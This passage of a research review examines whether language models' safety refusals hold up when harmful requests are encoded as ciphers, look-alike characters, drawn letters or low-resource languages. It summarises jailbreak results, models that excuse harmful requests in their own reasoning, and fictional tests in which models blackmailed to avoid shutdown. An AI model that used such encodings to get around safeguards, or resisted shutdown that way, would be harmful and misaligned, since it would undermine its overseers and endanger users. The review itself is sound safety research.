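Because d is 1 for the other three models, their results measure s about as directly as refusal rates can. Qwen and Tülu 3 refused no more harmless requests than in plain text, so b was probably close to zero and s is roughly the share of harmful requests they refused. That share was 0.86 for Qwen and 0.44 for Tülu 3, compared with 0.92 and 0.95 in plain text. Llama refused more harmless requests than in plain text, and adjusting for this puts its s a little under 0.4.

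Tülu 3 read every message but refused fewer than half of the harmful ones, which is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the prediction that the gap closes. Qwen, however, judged messages in bold letters almost as well as plain text, which counts somewhat against the prediction that the gap widens. Unless Alibaba included bold letters in its safety training, Qwen's refusals carried over to them without specific training.

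Tülu 3 refused 93% of harmful requests written in look-alikes but only 44% of those in bold letters. The separation measure from the blank-image study, which adjusts for a model's general readiness to refuse, was about 2.6 in plain text, 1.45 in look-alikes (from the same run as the bold letters) and 1.40 in bold letters. By this measure, both encodings reduced Tülu 3's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones by about the same amount, but look-alikes made it more ready to refuse and bold letters made it less ready.

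The formula, by contrast, attributes the extra refusals in look-alikes to appearance and gives an s of just under 0.9 there. The two calculations make different assumptions about how strange text affects a model. It might trigger some refusals regardless of content, or it might lower the model's threshold for refusing, and refusal rates alone can't show which happens.

All four models are tiny by late-2026 standards, and neither of the two usable encodings is spatial. Zhang and colleagues chose their encodings and cut-offs using the same 200 requests they report on, so a fresh set might give a less clear result. The harm gaps varied by up to 6 points across repeated runs.

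No one seems to have published how often models refuse harmless requests written in drawn letters. Zhang and colleagues read eleven papers on attacks that transform the input, including *ArtPrompt*, and found only one that reports how often models refuse harmless requests transformed the same way. In that study, Handa and colleagues (2025) rewrote harmful requests to be safe while keeping the alarming words. Under one cipher, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b wrongly flagged 40% of these safe requests.

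### Refusing to decode, and responding well to what was decoded

There is some evidence that larger models refuse more selectively. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, asked five commercial models from 2024 to decode messages without acting on them. Some messages were harmless, and others were harmful instructions or the opening words of harmful answers.

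Claude 3.5 Sonnet read the encoded messages best. Its results on three simple ciphers include how often it recovered a message exactly and a score from 0 to 1 for how much of the original wording appeared in its reply.

| Cipher | Harmless messages recovered exactly | Harmful instructions recovered exactly | Overlap in wording, harmful instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caesar (letters shifted along the alphabet) | 99% | 64% | 0.65 |
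| Morse code | 95% | 61% | 0.64 |
| Atbash (alphabet reversed) | 90% | 58% | 0.89 |

The exact scores fall by about a third in every row, but for different reasons. In Caesar and Morse, the overlap is barely higher than the share of messages recovered exactly, so when Claude failed, it usually produced almost none of the message, as it would if it had refused. In Atbash, Claude recovered most of the wording, so many of its failures were small errors.

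Claude decoded 99% of the harmless messages in Caesar cipher, so the cipher alone didn't make it refuse. It must have read at least part of the harmful messages before declining them, which means its refusals followed meaning in an encoding it reads almost perfectly. However, the harmless messages were ordinary texts, not matched to the harmful ones by theme, so Claude may have reacted to alarming subjects more than to harmful intent. GPT-4o held back much less. Its overlap score in Caesar fell only from 0.98 on harmless messages to 0.95 on harmful instructions.

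Maskey and colleagues would prefer a model to decode a harmful instruction, notice the harm and respond with discretion. They don't regard refusing to decode as good behaviour. A moderator who finds an encoded message on a forum, for example, may have a legitimate reason to ask what it says, and reading out a harmful instruction is not the same as carrying it out. They would still want the model to hold back when the decoded text would itself be a harmful answer.

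Claude showed roughly the opposite pattern. Averaged over four ciphers, its exact recovery was 25 points lower for harmful instructions than for harmless text, and 20 points lower for harmful answers. Maskey and colleagues see the preferred pattern in GPT-4o mini, with drops of 17 and 18 points, but a one-point difference is too small to mean much. The harmful answers were also short opening lines with little dangerous content, so there was less reason to withhold them.

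Researchers should measure d with harmless messages. A model may understand a harmful message but decline to decode it, and counting that refusal as a reading failure would make d too low. This was not a problem with the small models that Zhang and colleagues tested, which restated harmful and harmless requests about equally often.

### Recognising harm and refusing are separate inside a model

Whether better reading raises s depends on which step an encoding disrupts: recognising the harm, or declining once the model has recognised it.

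Early work looked mainly at refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found one direction, or pattern of internal activity, that controlled whether chat models refused. Suppressing it largely stopped them from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. These results don't establish that the direction also represents harmfulness, though it is easy to read them that way.

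Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether they will refuse it. They recorded the activity of models including Llama 3 and Qwen2 at the last token of the user's request and again a few formatting tokens later, at the last token before the reply. At the first point, harmful requests clustered together whether or not the model went on to refuse them. At the second, requests clustered by whether the model would refuse them, so harmful requests that it would accept lay close to harmless ones.

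They then tested whether the harm signal influences a model's judgement or merely accompanies it. After each harmless request, they added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, and the model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". Strengthening the harm direction changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly". Strengthening the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", even though it made models refuse harmless requests without the added question.

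A reader of the researchers' online summary objected that answering "No" is not a refusal, so the experiment might cast doubt on whether the second direction controls refusing at all. The researchers replied that the direction mostly carries the signal for producing the words models use to refuse, which may be shallower than a decision to decline. The objection seems fair, but it is a stronger reason to rename the second direction than to doubt that the two directions do different things.

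According to the summary, harm directions vary more between categories of risk than refusal directions do. As a model gets better at reading drawn text, it may therefore learn to recognise some kinds of harm in it before others.

Later work found similar splits. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) studied attacks spread over several turns of a conversation and found that the harm signal separated harmful from harmless content more consistently than the refusal signal did. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) is closer to the case of encodings because it followed requests in several languages through one multilingual model. A simple classifier could identify a request's language from the model's activity 99.6% of the time at the first layer, only 40% at layer 11, and 96% at layer 18. The middle layers had removed much of the language-specific information, and the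 model detected harm in those layers.

Refusal depended on a different change, small in the early layers and much larger in the late ones. Its direction was almost unrelated to the harm direction (cosine at most 0.10, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no overlap). Such a model can detect harm in every language but refuse more reliably in some than in others. Aziz and colleagues found a similar pattern in languages with little training text, though the harm signal was also weaker there.

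If drawn words reached the same middle layers as typed words, the model might recognise harm in them without any special training. That would support the prediction that the safety gap will close, but the model would still have to refuse once it recognised the harm.

*HARC* (2026) proposes fine-tuning that ties the harm and refusal directions together and reports better safety with no loss of general ability. If that link also held for encoded text, a model would be more likely to refuse in any format where it recognised harm.

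Zhang and colleagues tried to find out which of the two steps fails in encoded text, but had to withdraw their first answer. They located a harm direction using plain requests, and it separated harmful from harmless encoded versions of the same requests almost perfectly. But the models could read the encoding, so the method may have only matched each encoded request to its plain version. When the researchers tested it on requests they had not used to locate the direction, its scores fell to between 0.62 and 0.81, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

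These scores were lower than those for unseen requests in plain text, which suggests that the encoding weakened the harm signal. Zhang and colleagues do not claim this, because they had only 100 requests of each kind and did not test whether changing the signal would change the refusals. If the encoding did weaken the signal, better reading could help restore it. If the signal was intact and the models ignored it, the remedy would be to connect it to refusals.

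A model's internal processing may matter more as models write out less of their reasoning. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Such a model might decode a drawing without writing out an English version like the one that helped o1 refuse a request in ROT13.

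### Training improved both formats and left the distance between them

Developers can also raise s through training. Researchers can study how this works in Tülu 3 because its developers released a version after each of the three stages described earlier, all built from the same base model. Zhang and colleagues tested every version in plain text and in look-alikes.

| After training on | Plain: harmful / harmless refused | Harm gap | Look-alikes: harmful / harmless refused | Harm gap | Encoding-based safety gap |
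|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers | 100% / 45% | 55 points | 99% / 79% | 20 points | 35 points |
| Preferred answers | 96% / 17% | 79 points | 90% / 61% | 29 points | 50 points |
| Checkable problems | 96% / 16% | 80 points | 94% / 48% | 46 points | 34 points |

From the first version to the last, the harm gap rose by 25 points in plain text and by 26 in look-alikes. The second rise is unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval 14 to 38 points). Training clearly improved how the model handled encoded requests, but it improved plain text just as much, so encoded requests remained about as far behind as before.

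Almost all of this came from harmless requests. The first version refused nearly all harmful requests in both formats, but also many harmless ones, and further training mainly taught it to stop refusing the harmless ones. Refusals of harmful requests written in look-alikes fell from 99% to 94%, so exposure may have risen slightly. A typical attack benchmark would have shown no improvement or a slight decline.

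Zhang and colleagues first saw refusals of harmless encoded requests fall at each training stage, and concluded that training was gradually restoring the model's judgement on encoded text. They withdrew the claim when they measured plain text and found that the model was refusing less there too.

The encoding-based safety gap changed less steadily than the totals suggest. It first grew to 50 points, then shrank to 34 during training on checkable problems, which left the plain-text gap almost unchanged. Training for ability may have improved judgement in the encoding, as OpenAI's argument would predict. But with only 100 requests of each kind, some of the 17-point rise in the encoded harm gap could be due to chance.

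The harm gaps for plain text and look-alikes also can't keep rising in parallel, because a harm gap can't exceed 100 points and Tülu 3 had already reached 80 in plain text. If later training kept adding equal amounts to both, plain text would reach the limit first and look-alikes would then start to catch up. Results from one training recipe for one small model can't show whether that happens.

### How far safety training reaches beyond its examples

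Anthropic found a similar mismatch in Claude 4, whose safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools. In fictional tests where Anthropic's models could act as agents, some of them resorted to blackmail to avoid a shutdown. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this largely to gaps in what the safety training covered. They suspect that a model in an unfamiliar setting falls back on patterns from pretraining, which is close to Wei and colleagues' explanation for Base64.

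Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in situations much like the tests, but its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also explained the ethical reasons for the AI's choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with a larger set of examples.

Training on a very different set of examples worked equally well with about 1/28 as much text. In these conversations, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice, so the model had no tools and no decision of its own to make. The model trained on them also behaved better in a broader audit than the versions trained on near-copies of the tests.

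By analogy, a developer who trains a model to refuse requests in look-alikes, then in bold letters, then in drawn letters might fix refusals in those three formats and few others. Teaching the model why a request is harmful could carry over to more formats, because the reasons don't depend on the format. But Kutasov and colleagues consider direct training sensible for narrow problems, such as one particular jailbreak. Drawn letters alone might qualify, but encodings as a whole probably don't, since people can invent and combine them faster than a developer can collect examples. OpenAI makes a similar point about uses of AI in general in a 2026 paper on training for beneficial behaviour, saying it is increasingly hard to train for every situation.

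Variety in format also helped. Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and more varied background instructions to ordinary chat exercises. The users' requests stayed the same and the tools were never needed, yet the model improved faster on the tests with agents. A developer could similarly add tables, diagrams and drawn headings to safety examples. Whether this would help with drawn requests is a guess, and the measured effect with tools was small.

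Lindsey, however, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes adding a training stage between pretraining and the later stages, using documents about well-behaved and badly behaved AIs. The effects tended to disappear once the model learned to reason, and did not carry over to more realistic tests with chats and agents.

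Kutasov and colleagues had found that the benefits of training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, survived later reinforcement learning. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the companies used different models, documents and later training. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) also reports that documents of this kind have a lasting influence. Two models with identical later training ended up with different values depending on which description of intended behaviour they had first been trained on. A method that works in one company's training may not work in another's, and none of these experiments tested encoded text.

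The strongest case for optimism comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which Claude Opus 4.8 developed training methods against ten kinds of failure, including compliance with jailbreaks. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the AI had not trained against, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They did better than methods from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

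This approach needs a benchmark to improve on. If the benchmark for drawn letters contained only harmful requests, the AI could get a perfect score by teaching the model to refuse every drawing. Chen and colleagues also checked that their methods largely preserved general ability, but an ordinary ability test without ASCII art would not detect these unnecessary refusals.

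## Whether reasoning step by step helps a model judge what it decodes

A reasoning model can turn an encoded request into plain words before judging it, as o1 did with ROT13. How much this helps depends on how often the model does it. Let w be the share of decoded requests that a model writes out in plain words, and suppose that it judges those as well as typed text. Then

*s = w·s(plain) + (1 − w)·s(encoded)*

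Tülu 3 had an s of about 0.95 in plain text and 0.44 in bold letters. If a model with those values first wrote out 80% of bold-letter requests in plain text, its s for bold-letter requests would be 0.85, without any new safety training.

When a model decodes a request in its step-by-step reasoning, it may not respond as it would if the user had typed the request plainly. Safety training examples mostly show a user's request followed by a reply, whereas the decoded words appear in the model's own text, perhaps as the solution to a puzzle.

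### Teaching a model the rules as well as the answers

Deliberative alignment, the method behind o1, trains a model to react to what it finds in its notes. OpenAI blames many failures of earlier safety training on two things. Models had to answer at once, and they had to infer the rules from large numbers of labelled examples. The new method has four steps:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
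2. This model receives requests together with the text of the relevant safety rules, and writes out its reasoning and an answer. A second model, which also has the rules, filters out poor examples.
3. OpenAI removes the rules from the inputs and trains the model to imitate the examples that remain. The model now sees only the request but has to produce reasoning that refers to the rules, so it has to learn what they say.
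4. In reinforcement learning, the second model scores the replies against the rules, and the first model learns to reason in ways that score well.

Nobody has to write or label an answer by hand. This could help with encodings, since Wei and colleagues warned that human labellers may struggle with obfuscated text. The paper's introduction, which *LLMs之o3* reprints with a Chinese translation, adds that fewer people are qualified to label models' answers as the models improve. It also reports that imitating the examples gives the model a strong habit of reasoning about safety, which reinforcement learning then refines.

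OpenAI tested o1, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests with known jailbreaks, and XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to kill a Python process. The o1 models resisted jailbreaks better and refused fewer harmless requests. Simply refusing more requests overall can't produce both results, so some of the improvement must come from better judgement.

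The claim that the method generalizes strongly to situations outside the safety training matters more for drawn letters. OpenAI's announcement gives no figure for unfamiliar encodings, so the ROT13 transcript is still the best illustration.

After decoding the message in that transcript, o1 wrote that the request was "disallowed or borderline disallowed" and that the user's business might be legal. It counted the user's wish to hide from the police against the request, but it also treated the cipher itself as a sign that the user was trying to get around the rules. The cipher would count equally against someone who sent a recipe in ROT13 for fun. A model that relied on this sign would wrongly decline more harmless requests after decoding them, which would raise f in the formula for the harm gap.

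Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, thinks the method works well for this limited purpose, but he points out that the jailbreaks in the tests were written before models reasoned about safety, and that new ones would target the reasoning. Researchers have since found jailbreaks that do this, even against models with this kind of training.

### Learning to refuse or learning to explain why

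OpenAI's comparison can't show how much of o1's advantage comes from its safety reasoning, because the four models differ in almost everything. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled comparison in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*. They trained two versions of Llama 3.1 on the same 5,000 harmful requests, along with 30,000 ordinary ones. One version learned to refuse harmful requests directly, while the other learned to reason about each harmful request first, following written guidelines, and then refuse. The researchers call the second method Safety Reasoning with Guidelines. GPT-4o wrote the training answers for both.

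These are the shares of harmful requests that drew harmful answers:

| Test | 8B, trained to refuse | 8B, trained to reason | 70B, trained to refuse | 70B, trained to reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 3.5% | 0% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Jailbreaks collected online | 45.5% | 4% | 70% | 4% |
| Role play (Self Cipher) | 58% | 0% | 94.5% | 0% |
| Reworded requests | 50% | 17% | 40% | 19% |
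| Persuasion | 92% | 44% | 72% | 38% |

Both methods worked on plain requests, but reasoning carried over much better to kinds of request absent from the training. Size alone was no protection, since the larger model trained only to refuse did worse than the smaller one on two of the four unfamiliar kinds. Despite its name, Self Cipher uses ordinary language, so none of these tests measures judgement of encoded text.

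Wang and colleagues argue that the models trained to refuse already contain enough knowledge about harm but fail to use it. When they scored the larger model on the best of 128 replies instead of one, its rate of harmful answers on the Self Cipher test fell from 94.5% to 35%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that refused only 5% of the time, for any reason, would have a 99.9% chance of refusing at least once in 128 attempts.

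A more useful experiment built up the reasoning in stages. On the online jailbreaks, a small model trained to refuse gave harmful answers to 31.5% of requests, and one trained to write out reasoning steps did so for 30%. The rate fell to 11% when training also taught the model to reflect on the safety of its reasoning and score it, and to 4.5% when the model also had to base its final reply on the score. Without that last requirement, one model scored its own reasoning 0.0 for safety and gave the harmful answer anyway. A model can therefore recognise harm in its written reasoning without refusing, as with the internal signals for harm and refusal.

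Reasoning steps alone cut harmful answers on the Self Cipher test from 50% to 2.5%, so plain reasoning is sometimes enough. But reasoning isn't always the best remedy. In a comparison on another Llama model, safety reasoning left the rate of harmful answers to persuasion attacks at 26%, while two methods that change a model's internal representations brought it to 4% and 2%. Wang and colleagues checked that their models could still write code and do mathematics, but not how often they refused harmless requests that sound alarming, so some of the improvement may come from models refusing those requests too.

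Training on reasons also made the models easier to correct later. An automated attack got harmful answers 58% of the time from the 70B model trained to reason. The researchers identified why the attack worked and added a guideline about it to the input, which cut the rate to 4%. For the model trained to refuse, the same guideline cut the rate only from 94% to 84%. A developer might similarly tell a model to write out any drawn text and judge the plain version, and a model trained to reason about safety would probably make better use of that instruction.

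### More thinking helps most when the rule is clear

Developers can also let a model reason for longer. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, varied how much computation OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini spent on reasoning while attackers tried to mislead them. In one task, the model had to solve a mathematics problem and ignore a marked passage, which attackers used to try to make it answer 42. On many tasks with a clear right answer, the attacks' success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned more. The researchers had not trained the models against these attacks.

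They contrast this with pretraining, where added computation has done little for robustness, and cite one earlier study in which models with more pretraining were less robust on jailbreak benchmarks. If both patterns hold for encodings, larger models would tend to widen the safety gap and longer reasoning would tend to narrow it.

Longer reasoning did not reliably help with realistic harmful requests. The attacker often found a way to phrase these so that answering did not clearly break the rules, and human judges disagreed about some of the answers. Decoding a drawn request removes doubt about its words, but not about whether a borderline request breaks the rules. Reasoning should therefore help most with requests that are obviously harmful in plain text.

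In some settings, the attacks became more successful as the models began to reason more, then less successful as they reasoned further. Zaremba and colleagues suggest that a model needs a minimum of computation to follow what the attacker wants. The third prediction describes the same rise and fall, with thinking time in place of general ability.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning adds more robustness to models that are already robust. It hypothesizes that reasoning helps more when the parts of an attack resemble the training data. Writing out a drawn request in plain text would bring it closer to that data, but extra reasoning would do little for a model that judges plain-text requests poorly.

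Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) report in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that smaller open models also become more robust when they think longer. The effect reverses if outsiders can see the reasoning. A model might work out part of a harmful answer in its reasoning before it refuses, and longer reasoning gives it more chances to do so. If each step had an independent 1% chance of containing something harmful, the chance of at least one harmful step would be about 10% over 10 steps and 63% over 100. Most safety tests, including the two in the next sections, grade only the final answer, so they would miss harmful content in the reasoning.

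### Models that talk themselves out of refusing

Reasoning ability alone does not seem to be enough to improve judgement, since training in mathematics, code or science can make models less safe. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2026) tested a range of open models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on 313 harmful requests in plain text, before and after harmless training in these subjects. The models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the requests before this training and to between 60% and 95% afterwards.

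The requests were in ordinary English, so d was close to 1 throughout and reading can't explain the change. If every harmful answer is a failure of judgement, s fell from above 0.95 to between 0.05 and 0.40. Some of the answers may have been only mildly harmful, because the scoring was strict, with a threshold of 2 on a scale from 1 (completely safe) to 5, but the drop is large enough that it is still hard to dismiss.

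The models often acknowledged that a request was harmful, then assumed without evidence that the user had an innocent purpose, and answered. This kind of reasoning accompanied 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, so something else must explain the rest. In more than 85% of these cases, the model had written that the request was harmful or illegal.

Yong and Bach also asked several of the models directly whether each request was safe, and the models correctly called 95% to 99% of them unsafe. This is weaker evidence than it seems because all the requests were harmful, so a model that always answered "unsafe" would have scored 100%. Their best evidence comes from an experiment in which, whenever a model wrote a sentence that excused the request, they had it rewrite the sentence until the excuse was gone. The original sentences clearly strengthened an internal signal for compliance and weakened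 one for harm, while the replacements hardly changed either. Strengthening the harm signal after an excuse brought back many of the refusals.

This is a serious problem for the prediction that the gap closes. Training on grid puzzles, which could make a model better at reading drawn letters, closely resembles the harmless training in these experiments. It might raise d and lower s, and both changes increase exposure. Purely spatial training might do less damage than extensive mathematics training, but one family of models showed the damage after only 1,000 examples.

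Yong and Bach repaired the model by adding just 50 examples of safety reasoning to those 1,000 and retraining it. It then refused more than 95% of harmful requests and was as good at mathematics and science as before. About 37% of its safe replies still contained excuses, but it no longer acted on them. The main tests included no harmless requests, so they don't show whether the repair also made the model refuse those.

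### Reasoning ability or practice in reasoning about safety

Practice in reasoning about safety seems to matter more for a model's judgement than reasoning ability does. In Yong and Bach's experiments, the model's judgement collapsed as its reasoning ability rose, until it received a few safety examples. In Wang and colleagues' work, writing out reasoning steps barely helped against the online jailbreaks until the training also covered reflection on safety.

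Reminding a model to think about safety works much less well than training it on safety reasoning. *ThinkSafe* (2026) compared the two on Qwen3-1.7B, a very small reasoning model. One method put a short safety cue at the start of the model's reasoning and left the rest unsupervised. The other trained the model on safety reasoning it had generated itself. Averaged over three benchmarks, the model gave harmful answers 46.62% of the time with the cue and 22.51% with the training. A third method, which taught models to refuse without real reasoning, made an even smaller Qwen model refuse 83.6% of the harmless requests in XSTest.

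The results for o1 don't show whether reasoning itself helps, because the model had both strong reasoning and safety training. In the *o1 system card* (2024), OpenAI credits reasoning about the rules for o1's resistance to known jailbreaks, but also warns that greater intelligence brings new risks. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), a study of open models, attributes some of the unsafe behaviour that remains after safety training to the base model.

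A model can't reason about a message it has failed to decode, so ability still matters for drawn text in a way it doesn't for plain text. Safety practice is easier to supply than ability, but the 50 examples in Yong and Bach's repair were plain-language exercises, and nobody seems to have tested whether such a repair works for encoded requests.

### The same model with reasoning on and off

Many open models let a user switch written reasoning on or off, so researchers can test how it affects judgement without changing the model. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) does this with Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B, using 2,500 harmful requests and 2,885 harmless ones.

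Reasoning did not lead any of the four models to both refuse more harmful requests and refuse fewer harmless ones. GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more of both kinds when it reasoned, while the other three tended to answer more of both. The usual decision stayed the same for 70% to 97% of requests, depending on the model and the kind of request. Much like the blank image in the earlier experiments, reasoning had more effect on how readily the models refused than on how well they told harmful requests from harmless ones.

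The models seem to decide very early. A simple classifier given a model's internal activity at the first token of its reasoning could predict whether the model would refuse, with scores of 0.84 to 0.95, where guessing gives 0.5. Once a model had written a fifth of its reasoning, different continuations from the same point nearly always led to the same decision. About 74% of the passages that seemed to weigh up the request came when the decision was already almost fixed. Ri and colleagues also tested existing methods meant to make models deliberate about safety. These mostly made the models refuse more harmless requests, which is a reason for caution about the gains from safety reasoning described above.

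An early decision can still be a good one when the request is in plain text, since the model has everything it needs before it starts to write. Encoded requests may be different, because a model that has to decode a drawing in writing doesn't know what the request is when it writes its first token and needs the reasoning to find out. Researchers could check this by training the same sort of classifier on drawn requests. If it could separate harmful drawings from matched harmless ones at the first token, the model would have to be decoding them before it writes anything. If it could predict refusals but not separate the two kinds, the model would probably be reacting to how the drawings look.

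*Path-Lock Expert* (2026) found that models with a reasoning switch often keep reasoning to some extent when it is off, so comparing the two modes would make the effect of reasoning look smaller than it is. *One Model, Two Modes* (2026) measures harmful answers and unnecessary refusals separately in each mode of the same model for image input. None of these comparisons uses drawn letters or other spatially arranged text.

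For such text, switching reasoning on could easily increase exposure. When Hou and colleagues raised o4-mini's reasoning effort, its score on one board-game task rose by a factor of 2.3. If a model's ability to decode drawn requests rose by the same factor, the share of decoded requests it misjudges would have to fall by 57% to keep exposure from rising. In plain text, reasoning changed the usual decision on at most 30% of requests, and in three of the four models the changes were mostly towards answering. To offset a gain in decoding that large, reasoning would have to improve judgement far more on drawn requests than it did on plain ones, which is possible if the model judges the drawing badly but the written-out words well.

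## Whether partial comprehension is the most dangerous stage

If the gap widens and then closes, harmful answers should be most common when a model half understands a request. Nobody seems to have tested this on drawn letters, but a study of two Nigerian languages comes close. Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, sent six models 400 harmful requests in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Native speakers then judged a sample of the replies. They scored separately whether each reply was harmful, whether it was helpful and whether it showed that the model had understood. These are the results for Yoruba:

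| Model | Understood | Harmful replies | Helpful replies | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 8% | 1% | 5% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 11% | 3% | 0% |
| Aya-101 | 28% | 25% | 22% | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 31% | 31% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 72% | 41% | 57% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92% | 6% | 32% | 55% |

As predicted, harmful replies rise with understanding up to GPT-4o mini and then drop sharply. But the drop depends entirely on Gemini, and each figure comes from only about 120 replies. Gemini and GPT-4o mini were about equally safe in English, with 13% and 18% harmful replies, so something about Yoruba separated them. It could have been Gemini's better understanding, or Google may have included more African languages in its safety training. The study also had no harmless requests, so it can't show how much of Gemini's caution was good judgement.

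The two Llama models seem to show harmful replies rising before the peak, but don't clearly show them falling after it. In Yoruba, which both models understood poorly, the larger one gave more harmful replies than the smaller one. In Pidgin, which they understood 50% and 68% of the time, the larger model gave fewer (31%, down from 46%). But it was also safer in English, where harmful replies fell from 34% to 16%, so the gap between Pidgin and English didn't close (12 points for the smaller model and 15 for the larger).

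The comprehension scores have a flaw that matters for any future test. Annotators scored GPT-4o mini as understanding 50% of the English requests and 72% of the Yoruba ones, which is hard to believe. It refused 47% of the English requests, and the annotators may have counted bare refusals as showing no understanding. Only Gemini refused often in Yoruba, so this problem has little effect on the table above.

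### What half-known languages can show about drawings

A model that half knows a language may pick up the subject of a request but miss what the user wants. Aziz and colleagues had found that an internal harm signal survives in languages with little training text, but their harmless requests were clearly harmless. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, ran a similar test with harmless requests worded to sound harmful. They trained a classifier on Qwen2.5-7B's internal activity in English and applied it to nine other languages. These are six of them, with 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing:

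| Language | Harmful against clearly harmless | Harmful against harmless but alarming |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Vietnamese | 1.000 | 0.981 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

In Amharic, the signal separated harmful requests from unrelated harmless ones almost perfectly, but it was close to useless when the harmless ones used alarming words. Machine translation may have made some requests less clear, and the Amharic translations were the worst. But translation quality can't fully explain the drop, because the Telugu and Vietnamese translations were about equally good and the score fell ten times as far in Telugu as in Vietnamese. A second model showed the same pattern.

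A model can also recognise that a request is harmful and still fail to refuse it. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that harmful requests in four African languages mostly produced less than 10% of the refusal signal that they produced in English, although the models seemed to represent the concepts.

The review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes models becoming less safe and following instructions less reliably as a language's resources shrink. Their answers also become less useful, so more harmful answers don't automatically mean more damage.

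These results make it plausible that a model could understand a drawn request well enough to help but not well enough to see the harm. They are a poor guide to how long that stage would last. The words in a drawing are usually English, so a model that recovers the letters knows what the words mean and how people use them, whereas a model reading Amharic can see every letter and still not know the word. The dangerous stage could therefore be much shorter for drawn letters, ending roughly when the model can read them.

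### Losing part of the message

"Partial comprehension" has so far covered several different failures, and not all of them imply a peak in danger. In the simplest, the model recovers only part of the message. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (Maskey, Zhu and Naseem, 2025) tested how well seven models could decode harmless texts. GPT-4o mini exactly recovered 41% of the texts in a Caesar cipher. The average similarity between its answers and the originals, measured by how many letters would have to change, was 0.86, compared with about 0.19 for a completely wrong guess. Its failed attempts must therefore have averaged about 0.76, so most were near misses.

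A nearly correct reading can still lose the point of a sentence. One text advised patients with hypertension to monitor their blood pressure. GPT-4o mini turned "patients with hypertension" into "patience with your expectations", and its answer scored 0.95. A reader could still infer the disease from the mention of blood pressure. In another text, Gemini turned the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9 into a "blue box9", and nobody could recover the original term from the rest of the text.

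Whether a lost word makes a model more dangerous depends on what the word was for. Suppose a model reads each important word with probability p. It needs m words to give a useful answer and one further word to see that the request is harmful, and it always refuses if it sees the harm. If its mistakes are independent, the chance of a harmful answer is

*pᵐ(1 − p)*

This is highest at p = m/(m + 1). With m = 1, the peak is 25% and comes when the model reads half the words. With m = 4, it is 8% and comes when the model reads 80% of them. Longer requests should therefore have a lower peak that comes later.

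But if the model needs the word that reveals the harm in order to answer, the chance is zero at every p. Many blatant requests are like this, since nobody can explain how to make something without knowing what it is. Losing words should be most dangerous when the harm lies in a separate detail, such as what the user intends to do with the answer.

Average scores can also hide which part a model has missed. In *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026) tested six recent commercial models on images with two layers of text, both of which people could read. At high resolution, most of the models read one layer about as well as people did but almost never read the other in full. A score averaged over both layers would make such a model seem to partly read each one.

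### Guessing a word from its context

A model can also supply a word it hasn't actually read. *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (Liang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-OCR, which reads text from heavily compressed images. At the strongest compression, its precision was about 90% on ordinary pages and about 20% on pages of random letters. With more image detail, it reached 62% on the random letters. PaddleOCR-v5, a traditional system that recognises characters separately from interpreting them, lost only 4.9 points on random text. *MonkeyOCRv2* (2026) also found that the advantage of meaningful text over scrambled text grew as image resolution fell. Guessing seems to matter most when text is only partly legible, which is also when danger is supposed to peak.

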